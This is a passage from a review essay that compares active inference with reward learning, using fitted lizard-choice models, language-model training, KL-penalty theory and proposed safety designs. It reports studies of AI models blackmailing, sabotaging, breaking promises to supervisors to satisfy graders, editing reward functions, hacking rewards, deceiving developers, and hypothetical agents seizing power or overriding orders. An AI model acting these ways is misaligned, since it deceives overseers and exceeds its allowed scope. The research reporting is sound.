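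In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) gives a small example of how little expected free energy can reveal about a system's causal structure. The example compares two networks of three on-off units, in which each unit copies the state of one unit with 75% accuracy. In one network the three units copy each other in a ring. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When all the units are on, each possible next state is as likely in one network as in the other. Both networks therefore have the same expected free energy, about 0.57 bits, although a signal can travel through all three units only in the ring. The example covers a single step from one starting state, and an experimenter who started the networks in other states could tell them apart. Tanabe adds that one can always rewrite surprise as a minimized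 free energy, so the rewriting is no evidence that a system makes inferences.

The free-energy principle does not distinguish between active inference and reward learning. Keramati and Gutkin's reward learner keeps its temperature near 37 °C, as does an agent with a prior preference for warmth, and the principle describes both equally well. Evidence for the principle therefore does not support active inference's claim that animals store their goals as prior preferences, which needs separate evidence.

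### Writing the prior after the choice

Byrnes also describes a lizard that moves to warm spots when it feels cold and to cool spots when it feels hot. One description of this behavior is that the lizard predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Another, which Byrnes finds clearer, is that it learns from a reward equal to the outside temperature when it feels cold and minus the outside temperature when it feels hot.

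Suppose a researcher watches a lizard choose between a sunny rock and a shaded one on 100 summer mornings, and it takes the shade 70 times. An active inference agent with a precision of 1 and a prior preference of 0.7 for feeling cool would do the same. If the lizard had taken the shade 20 times, a preference of 0.2 would have fitted just as well. Because the preference is chosen to match the record, nothing the lizard did could have contradicted it.

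A reward function can also be fitted to whatever the lizard does. If the lizard chooses by the same noisy rule, a reward of 0.85 for shade and 0 for sun also makes it choose shade on 70 mornings out of 100, and changing the shade reward to −1.39 lowers that to 20. Byrnes's reward, which changes sign with how the lizard feels, was also written to match what the lizard does. Reward learning avoids this problem only where someone else sets the reward, as when an experimenter gives out juice or money and knows the amount before the animal chooses. Even then, the researcher usually has to estimate from the choices how much the animal cares about juice.

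A researcher can test a fitted model by using it to predict behavior in a new situation. Suppose passing clouds shade a third rock half the time, and the lizard must choose between this rock and the fully shaded one. Each model in the table fits the first 100 mornings perfectly.

| Model fitted to the first 100 mornings | Predicted share of choices for the patchy rock |
|---|---|
| Reward for shade | 40% |
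| Standard expected free energy, with clouds treated as pure chance | 40% |
| Matching a preference, precision 1 | 57% |
| Matching a preference, precision 4 | 91% |

The reward model can only predict 40%, so any clearly different result would refute it. The matching model can fit any result from 40% upwards, because the first 100 mornings fix only the product of its precision and its log preference and leave its precision free to vary. Its preference for coolness is 0.7 at a precision of 1 and 0.55 at a precision of 4. Standard active inference can also fit any result in that range if the theorist decides that the lizard sees the clouds as a hidden fact it could learn about.

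None of these models can produce a result below 40%. But a theorist who found such a result could fit it by adding a hidden context, such as windy days, with its own preferences. A reward theorist could do the same with a reward that depends on the wind, or could match the higher results by adding a bonus for variety. The complete class theorem guarantees that any sensible rule of choice can be rationalized by some prior, so a theorist who is free to add contexts can always find another explanation.

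More observations can remove this freedom. Suppose the researcher first offers a rock that is shaded three mornings in four, and the lizard chooses it over full shade 60% of the time. That fixes the matching model's precision at about 1.1, so the model must predict 58% for the half-shaded rock. If the lizard chose that rock on only 40 of 100 mornings, the result would be more than three standard errors below the prediction and would count against the model. It would count equally against a reward learner with an equivalent bonus for variety.

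Active inference, like reward learning, is more flexible when the modeller leaves more choices open. In practice, modellers have more such choices in active inference. Besides the preferences and the precision, they choose which facts are hidden from the agent and which version of expected free energy it uses.

### Whether active inference models can fail to fit

The specific models include claims that could be false. Friston and Parr write that the framework generates hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology, and the hypothesis that dopamine signals precision has already run into difficulties in animal experiments. But Colombo and Wright note that a failed model need not count against the theory behind it. Predictive coding, for example, is only one of several procedures that could minimize free energy, so if the brain turned out not to use it, a theorist could switch to another.

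It is also hard to find predictions unique to active inference. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, tries to separate the distinctive predictions from those shared with other Bayesian theories. *Prediction in action*, a review written to answer such complaints, acknowledges that critics often raise the problem. The choice experiments did not isolate a unique prediction, because their reinforcement learners lacked an information bonus that would have let them make the same predictions as active inference.

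A recovery test on simulated choices can show whether a model can lose a comparison with its rivals. In *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, Poschl (2026) ran one with three active inference models and also simulated two Q-learners, which work on different principles.

The simulated agents played a game with two options, left and right. In stable periods the better option won 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. In volatile periods they won 70% and 30% of the time, and the better option switched sides every ten rounds. An agent could also ask for a hint, which was right 85% of the time, or do nothing. One active inference model had a constant precision, and another lowered its precision when its estimate of the better option was uncertain. The third switched between two strategies depending on whether it inferred that the period was stable or volatile, and it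 asked for more hints in volatile ones.

Each simulated agent played five runs of 400 rounds. Poschl fitted the models to four fifths of a run and scored them on the remaining fifth. The results below are his scores converted into the average probability each model assigned to those remaining choices. Guessing among the four actions gives 25%.

| Agent that made the choices | Model with constant precision | Model with varying precision | Model with two strategies |
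|---|---|---|---|
| Constant precision | 96% | 92% | 75% |
| Varying precision | 94% | 91% | 76% |
| Two strategies | 31% | 35% | 68% |
| Q-learner, 10% random moves | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Q-learner, graded choice | 25% | 25% | 24% |

The active inference models did no better than guessing on the Q-learners' choices. Poschl concludes that these models cannot match every way of choosing.

The Q-learner with graded choice is weaker evidence for this than the other one. It picks the actions it values more only slightly more often. If a win counts as 1 and everything else as 0, it can never pick any action more than 48% of the time with its settings. Its choices are close to random, so even the correct model could not have predicted them well. The other Q-learner is a proper test because it takes the action it values most at least 90% of the time. A model using the same values would give its choices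 an average probability of about 70%, while the active inference models gave them at most 25%. Poschl did not fit a Q-learning model for comparison, so the size of the gap is only an estimate.

The models also failed partly because he held their preferences fixed. A win always had a log preference of 5 and a loss −5, and the first two models could adjust only their precision. This meant he couldn't set the prior after seeing the choice. The finding therefore applies only to active inference with preferences set in advance, and leaves open what it could fit if they were free to vary.

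The study also gives reasons for caution about fitted models. The model with varying precision did worse than the one with constant precision even on choices made by an agent with varying precision, so the method would have picked the wrong model. The two-strategy agent had a precision of 2 in volatile periods and 4 in stable ones, but in the run that Poschl reports in detail, the fit gave 5 for both, the highest value the search allowed. It did recover the extra hint-seeking in volatile periods. A researcher who wants to relate fitted precision to dopamine would first need to know that the fitting procedure can recover precision in the task at hand.

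### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, took a greater risk by publishing what would count as failure before collecting any data. He proves, for a particular family of models, that an agent unsure how far to trust its own prior beliefs minimizes expected free energy by stopping after a few pieces of evidence. From this he predicts that long reasoning should make language models worse at questions nobody can settle, such as forecasts of unprecedented events, but not at questions with definite answers.

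He gave seven language models 45 questions, including 31 for which the correct response was "cannot be determined". The models answered either directly or after being told to reason at one of four lengths. The prediction would pass if there was a probability above 95% that reasoning did more harm on the unanswerable questions than on the others, and if it lowered accuracy on the unanswerable ones by an estimated six percentage points or more, excluding exactly six. It would fail if the evidence pointed the other way with the same confidence, or if the extra harm was real but the loss was under three points. Any other result would be inconclusive.

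The prediction passed, with a probability of 1.00 and an estimated loss of 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Accuracy on the questions with definite answers hardly changed.

The result was sensitive to how Bogdan analysed it, though. He first planned to count the reasoning steps that each model actually wrote. Before collecting the data, he switched to the length each model had been told to write. On the original analysis, the effect went in the opposite direction, strongly enough to count as a failure under his rule. The change was sensible, because a model may write more when a question is hard for it, and when Bogdan corrected for this, the predicted effect came back. In another check, he allowed reasoning to affect some questions more than others, and the probability fell to 0.935, just below his threshold. Because the plan was public, readers can judge both results for themselves.

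The experiment tested a narrower claim than the theory. To get from the theorem to the experiment, Bogdan had to assume that a step of written reasoning is a piece of evidence, and that a question without an answer makes a language model uncertain about the reliability of its own beliefs. If the prediction had failed, either assumption could have been at fault. He acknowledges that a negative result could have left the theoretical claim intact if he had then found a flaw in the measurements or the benchmark. The prediction is also not unique to active inference. Someone who had never heard of expected free energy might expect a model that is told to reason at length to become unduly confident in an answer. The experiment also involved no prior preferences or rewards, so it has no bearing on where an agent's goals come from.

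### What a fair test would fix beforehand

To test the two accounts against each other, researchers would have to settle several things before seeing the data. Proponents of active inference would specify their version of expected free energy and which facts the participant treats as hidden, because either choice can change the prediction, as in the example of the lizard and the clouds. They would also measure preferences separately from the choices they want to predict. In the snack experiment, the researchers could have fixed each student's preferences from the ratings and the precision from half of the lotteries, then predicted the other half. Proponents of reward learning would have to do the same with rewards, and their model would include the information bonus and the forgetting that earlier comparisons left out. Both sides would then run simulations, including agents built on the rival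 account, to check that the experiment can distinguish the two accounts.

The two sides would also have to agree on a test for which their predictions differ. In the limited-offer game, the precision model still predicts bursts of dopamine in the rounds after a player has lost the offer, while the prediction-error account predicts none. The two sides could agree on the smallest burst that would count, then record dopamine in those rounds. If there were no bursts, the active inference side would have to give up the claim that dopamine signals precision, at least in the form used in the model. If there were bursts, the prediction-error side would have to explain them without adding a new reward after the fact.

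## Evidence from large language models

Researchers can train two copies of a large language model that differ only in their training text or in which behaviour was rewarded, and then compare how the copies behave. They can't raise the same animal twice on different experiences, so it is hard to trace where an animal's first preferences came from.

### Predicting text, then learning from feedback

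Developers train large language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each of hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to give the actual next token a higher probability P, which lowers the average of −ln P, the surprise that an active inference agent keeps low. Pretraining involves no reward, and the resulting base model will continue any text plausibly, including a villain's lines.

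The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human feedback, AI feedback or automatic graders. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. With AI feedback, another language model judges the answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, for example, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had a language model check answers against a constitution, a document that describes the character the developers want. Automatic graders test the result, for instance by running the code the model wrote.

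A reward theorist expects fine-tuning to determine most of a language model's values. Someone who thinks goals are predictions expects pretraining to determine them, because a base model produces the text it predicts and has no separate store of preferences like the distribution C in active inference.

### What reward strengthens

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning do not optimize reward. The model does not observe its reward during the task. The reward only determines how training changes the weights afterwards, strengthening whatever computations led to a high-scoring answer. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers a button that triggers the reward directly, its training has not made it inclined to press the button. On this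 view, a model's values depend on what was going on inside it when rewards arrived, and the reward function does not describe them.

Turner was writing about methods that adjust the agent's behaviour directly. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is plainly right for an agent that searches possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward.

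In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found evidence that training strengthens more than the final action. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested Claude on "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or sabotage research. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted in both sets, so the difference came from the reasoning. These experiments used imitation, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

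Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner concedes that language models, unlike the robot, know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because they have read about it. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the models already have. Turner still maintains that models that cheat on coding tests are exploiting a badly specified task and do not want the reward signal itself. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude edited its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the post replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what the grader checks than to what people intended.

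In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

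| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A preference for finishing tasks would have led the model to break the promise in both conditions, and a preference for pleasing the leadership would have led it to break the promise more often in the second, but the late version followed the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with arbitrary choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

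Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval, which goes further than Turner expected in 2022. The experiment does not show whether the model pursues that approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The result also fits both accounts of preference. The documents changed only the model's beliefs about what the grader likes, and its behaviour changed to match, as it would in an active inference agent with a fixed preference for the grader's approval. But that preference grew during reward training, as a reward theorist would predict.

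### Predictors that act

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models are already unusual active inference agents. They compare training to perception, since in both a generative model adjusts to reduce its prediction error. They count each token the model writes as a small action, because people follow its advice, programs run on its output, and its text ends up on the web. Some of these effects reach the text that developers train the next model on, so the model could make the world more like its predictions.

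Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models lack a fast loop from action back to perception. An animal sees the result of a movement at once, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to tighten, because models' outputs could end up in the next training set, developers could fine-tune models on their conversations with users, or models could learn continuously from the replies they receive. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves, much as a person watching dozens of security camera feeds can wave to find out which figure is them. They also predicted that models would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

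Part of the feedback loop is much tighter now. In the coding environments that Højmark's and Khursheed's teams used, a model runs a command, sees what happened and decides what to do next, over many steps. During reinforcement learning, the outcome also changes its weights. Models have become far more agent-like, as Kulveit and colleagues expected, but this is weak evidence for their explanation, because developers deliberately trained the models to act and used reward instead of prediction error as the feedback.

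The argument also has a gap, because pretraining fits the model to a fixed text and does not favour outputs for making later text easier to predict. If models' writing fills the web, the web may well become easier for later models to predict, but this would happen without the earlier models having any drive to make it so.

An experiment could test whether a model develops a drive to make users' replies more predictable. One copy of the model would keep learning, by prediction alone, from users' replies to its own messages. A second copy would learn in the same way from the same replies, but would not have written the messages. If only the first copy began to steer users towards predictable replies, that would be good evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' prediction, because a reward theorist would have no reason to expect it.

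### The target that a KL penalty sets

The closest mathematical link between the two accounts comes from a common method of training language models with human feedback. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training without the KL penalty, where the only aim is a high average reward r(x) for a whole text x. The best model then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, a result Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and milder versions have made models less fluent and more repetitive in tasks such as translation and summarization.

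Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, π₀. The trained model π maximizes

J(π) = E_π[ r(x) ] − τ D_KL[ π ‖ π₀ ]

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) over the texts that the trained model writes, so both terms fit inside one average:

J(π) = − τ E_π[ ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) − r(x)/τ ]

The last two terms are together minus the logarithm of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/τ). Dividing that product by its sum over all texts, Z, makes it a probability distribution:

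π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/τ) / Z

Putting π* into the average gives

J(π) = − τ D_KL[ π ‖ π* ] + τ ln Z

Z does not depend on the trained model, so raising J requires reducing the divergence from π*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as matching the target distribution π*, which is the pretrained model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. This target follows the exponential rule that turns rewards into preferences, with τ as the inverse of the earlier β and the pretrained model as an extra factor.

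For example, suppose the pretrained model has three possible replies to a question, and the reward model prefers the full answer.

| Reply | Reward | Pretrained model | Target, τ = 4 | Target, τ = 1 | Target, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodges the question | 0 | 60% | 52% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Short answer | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 5% |
| Full answer | 2 | 10% | 14% | 34% | 95% |

When a language model is trained on a reward with a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model, a strong penalty preserves most of its pretrained behavior, while a weak one brings it close to collapsing onto a few high-reward replies. The reward can only multiply the probabilities from pretraining, so a reply that the pretrained model would never write keeps zero probability however high its reward.

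Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which texts a good model would write. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, and mention active inference among the theories that treat an agent as a generative model with a desired distribution. They argue mainly that maximizing reward without matching a distribution leads to collapse, while some methods that match a distribution without maximizing reward work about as well as reward maximization with a penalty.

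The argument shows that matching matters, but it doesn't favour active inference over control as inference, the framework from which Korbak and colleagues derive the result. Their derivation contains no hidden states or epistemic value. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of an agent's steps, also starting from reinforcement learning.

The theorem also describes only the ideal end point of training. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues note that their view does not yet explain why, in training with human feedback, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

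### Changing what models read about AI

If a model acts out its predictions of what an AI would do, then changing the text about AI that it is trained on should change its behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI becomes treacherous itself. A reward theorist can accept that such text has some effect, since reward can only strengthen computations that are already there, but would expect reward to have the stronger effect when the two conflict.

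In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. Only some of the scenarios matched the invented documents.

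| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios that match the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than examples of badly behaved AI. Their effect extended to scenarios that the documents did not cover, and it persisted after post-training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

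One result fits the KL formula badly. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI misbehaved slightly more than the ordinary model before post-training, but less afterwards. Under the formula, the same reward would multiply both models' odds of misbehaving by the same factor, so the worse model would have stayed worse. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that post-training can do more than reweight the behaviours learned in pretraining. They suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour. Their tests were simple, with small models choosing between two written options.

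Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in much larger models. They trained a Claude model on documents about its constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters, and its blackmail rate in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test. Their explanation resembles the idea that goals are predictions. In their account, Claude's earlier safety training consisted mostly of chats, so when it acted alone in a company's email system, it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a sabotage scenario, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

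The improvement also lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, set the two influences against each other in models that assigned ships to trade routes. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the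 charter only 13% of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation as before.

The prediction account can accommodate this result, because Bayes' rule would lead to it too. The ambiguous examples contain no information about which motive is right, so the choice depends on the prior. Suppose the prior favours the charter by nine to one, and each conflicting example is nine times likelier if profit is the true motive. After one such example the odds are even, and after two they favour profit by nine to one. A learner that infers its own goal from examples should switch to profit long before the 164th. The result does count against the idea that a model acquires a fixed preference from text and keeps it, as the mammal keeps its preference for 37 °C.

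When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on equally ambiguous tasks, reading the charter had much less effect. In a version without written reasoning, it raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with examples but only 8 with rewards. Neither simple account predicts this difference, because the rewards favoured neither motive. In a version with reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the profitable ship anyway.

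Khursheed and colleagues taught a model a constitution through documents, examples and AI feedback, then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. The earlier training slowed the shift towards rule-breaking in one of their two settings but did not prevent it in either. When the model broke the rules, it was more likely than a model without that training to argue in its reasoning that they did not apply to the case.

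The documents a model has been trained on can also affect what it learns from a reward. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat on tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the models were first trained on documents that presented this kind of cheating as no sign of bad character. Khursheed and colleagues cite a later study in which similar documents did not prevent it, so the effect may depend on details of the training. If the effect holds up, the same reward for the same action can produce different values, depending on what the model takes the action to mean. This is consistent with Turner's argument, since a different understanding of the action involves different computations.

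These experiments count against the view that reward alone fixes a model's values, since models with identical post-training behaved differently. They also count against the view that a model simply acts out the character it has read about, since later examples and rewards could override that character. The positions in between are hard to tell apart because the KL formula multiplies a prediction by a reward, so supporters of either account can use it. A more distinctive prediction of active inference would be that a model should give up some reward to learn something it doesn't need for the task. None of these experiments tested that.

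## Proposed uses of active inference for AI safety

Some researchers think agents would be safer if developers gave them prior preferences instead of rewards. They hope such agents would avoid extreme actions, accept correction, and not engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted. Advocates of active inference have made five main proposals. Researchers have simulated one, in which a car decides when it may cross a traffic line, and the other four are only arguments.

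### A bounded reward that agents still hacked

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether capping the total reward prevents reward hacking by limiting what an agent can gain from it. It used a reward like Keramati and Gutkin's, which an agent receives for reducing a drive. In a small grid world, agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. The reward for each step was the drive before it minus the drive after it. Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can never exceed 0.75. Finishing the task quickly added almost 1 to the reward.

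Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all their needs to zero. With the button, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned a second task in none of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, agents learned the first task in every run.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and always found a way of solving it that earned more than 0.75, so the reward did not favour abandoning the task. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then solve the task, but the agents, which used a standard learning algorithm called PPO, never found it and kept choosing almost at random. A cap limits what an agent can gain by tampering, but tampering can still stop it from learning the task. An agent that planned with an accurate model of the grid would do better, whether its goal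 was a reward or a preference, though it would still press the button.

### Goals written as bounded distributions

Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues for preferences with the example of a laboratory robot told to complete an enzyme test efficiently. The sample unexpectedly turns acidic. A robot rewarded for speed might pour in concentrated base and splash corrosive liquid. Engineers could add a penalty for spills, but Wen objects that they would have to foresee every hazard. An active inference robot would have a preference distribution that makes spills and damaged enzymes improbable, so it would measure the acidity first and add the base slowly.

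But somebody has to think of spills before giving them a low probability, just as they would before penalizing them. The exponential rule turns the penalty into the preference. Epistemic value gives the robot a reason to measure the acidity first, but a reward learner that plans well would also measure it, because a wrong dose would reduce its reward.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) makes a related proposal, in which a language model does the reasoning and the generative model and preferences are written in plain English. A preference might be, for example, "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases". Higher-level agents pass preferences down to lower-level ones, with human values at the top. The main claimed benefit is that people could read and correct the goals, whereas Wen considers the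 usual numerical matrices no more transparent than the weights of a neural network.

The language model would score each plan by reasoning through two equivalent formulas for expected free energy until the answers agreed. Agreement would be a weak check, because the model could make the same mistake twice. Because a sentence is not a probability distribution, the mathematics applies only as well as the model interprets the sentence. Readable goals can also mislead, as when the shipping model endorsed its charter in conversation but chose the profitable ships. Wen warns of a similar gap between safe-sounding text and behaviour in models trained on a constitution. Wen plans to test the framework on a benchmark of visual puzzles but has run no experiments.

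Bounding an agent's goals is a more promising idea. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, suggests that "a 'paperclip stabilizer' is perhaps less threatening than a 'paperclip maximizer'", the hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Suppose a factory agent's preference for daily output is a bell curve centred on 100 clips with a standard deviation of 10. The log-probability of making 1,000 clips is 4,050 nats lower than that of making 100, so the agent has no reason to turn the world into clips.

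The shape of the preference limits the agent here. If the preferred probability rose with every extra clip, the agent would make as many as it could. A reward that falls with the squared distance from 100 clips would limit a reward learner in the same way. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that keeping to a setpoint reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward that Keramati and Gutkin designed. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes bounded variables for machines, such as energy and heat, each with a preferred range, and presents them as compatible with both active inference and reward learning.

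Bounded goals may also help an agent balance several objectives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls this a basic skill of all animals that current AI lacks, because developers usually add objectives together with fixed weights and one ends up dominating. A need with a setpoint stops competing once the agent has met it. But expected free energy also adds all preferences into one number, so a strong enough preference for finishing a task can outweigh a preference against spills. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead keeps the safety terms separate from the task reward and proves that they take priority over it.

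An agent that maximizes its chance of meeting a target always prefers more certainty, whereas one that matches its preference distribution can be certain enough. Suppose a factory's ordinary plan meets its quota 99% of the time, and seizing the neighbours' power supply would raise this to 99.99%. The maximizing agent would prefer to seize the power supply, but a matching agent whose preference distribution gives meeting the quota a 99% probability would prefer the ordinary plan.

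| Preferred probability of meeting the quota | Objective | Ordinary plan | Seizing the power supply | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Matching | 0 | 0.009 | Ordinary plan |
| 0.99 | Standard expected free energy, with failures as pure chance | 0.056 | 0.011 | Seizing the power supply |
| 0.99999 | Matching | 0.059 | 0.0001 | Seizing the power supply |
| 0.99999 | Standard expected free energy, with failures as pure chance | 0.115 | 0.001 | Seizing the power supply |

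The matching agent leaves the power supply alone only if its preference allows for about as many failures as ordinary work produces. Even then, the scores are so close that an agent with a precision of 4 would seize the power supply 49% of the time. A designer could add a preference against taking other people's electricity, but would have to foresee the problem first.

### Learning what other people prefer

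*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent should learn people's preferences instead of having its own written in. A 2022 paper by Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues, discussed in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, had already proposed solving alignment with active inference models of how people learn values.

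Da Costa and colleagues start from a definition:

well-being = ln P(d), harm = − ln P(d)

Here d is what a person has observed, and P is the probability that the person's own model gives to it. An assistant that does what its user wants and expects makes the user's observations probable, so it scores well. Da Costa and colleagues expect such an agent to be cautious because the risk term in expected free energy makes it avoid outcomes that are improbable under its preference, and the ambiguity term makes it ask questions when it is unsure what someone wants.

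They illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. In their sketch, the agent has a preference only about another person's harm, and it scores an action a by

G(a) = D_KL[ P(harm|a) ‖ P(harm) ] + E[ − ln P(o|harm) ]

The agent's preference, P(harm), is a probability distribution over harm to a person, and the probability could fall exponentially as harm increases. The agent would choose actions that minimize the sum of risk, which is how far the harm it predicts departs from this preference, and ambiguity, which is how unclearly its observations would reveal the harm. With several people, it would have a preference about everyone's harm together. Da Costa and colleagues expect an agent that follows Asimov's First Law, which is to protect people from harm, to learn the other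 two laws from it. The agent would learn to obey people, as the Second Law requires, by noticing that disobeying them harms them, and to protect itself, as the Third Law requires, by noticing that it has to exist to prevent harm.

An exponential preference does not make the agent cautious, however. If the preferred probability of a harm of size h is proportional to e⁻ʰ, the penalty is proportional to the harm, so a certain harm of 1 and a 10% chance of a harm of 10 have the same expected penalty. The KL divergence also favors spread-out outcomes, which lowers the gamble's total by 0.33, so the agent gambles. If the preference is instead half a bell curve, with a penalty of h²/2, the total is 0.5 for the certain harm and 4.7 for the gamble, so the agent chooses the certain harm. Da Costa and colleagues also suggest a threshold on well-being, which could have a similar effect. In each case,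 the agent's caution depends on the shape of the preference distribution the designer chooses.

The definition of harm has a deeper problem. A patient whom doctors have ignored for years might put the chance that the next one will ignore her at 0.9. By this definition, her well-being is ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the doctor ignores her and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if he listens, so a robot that minimized harm to her would try to have her ignored. Scoring outcomes by what she prefers would avoid this, but Da Costa and colleagues rely on a version of the theory in which a person's expectations are also their preferences.

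Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge other risks. Their agent would do what it thinks best for people even when ordered otherwise, so they want to limit its power to intervene until it has a superhuman understanding of what benefits people. A benevolent agent might tell white lies, and a hostile one could use its model of other people to manipulate them. Nobody has built the agent, which would first have to learn how other agents' models differ from its own. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM, a system that learns arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that some parts of their plan are practical. AXIOM shows that such agents can learn efficiently, but not that they would care about people. Reward learners could also have the goal of benefiting people, as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the drive-reduction reward to helping others.

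### Copying people, then changing only the results

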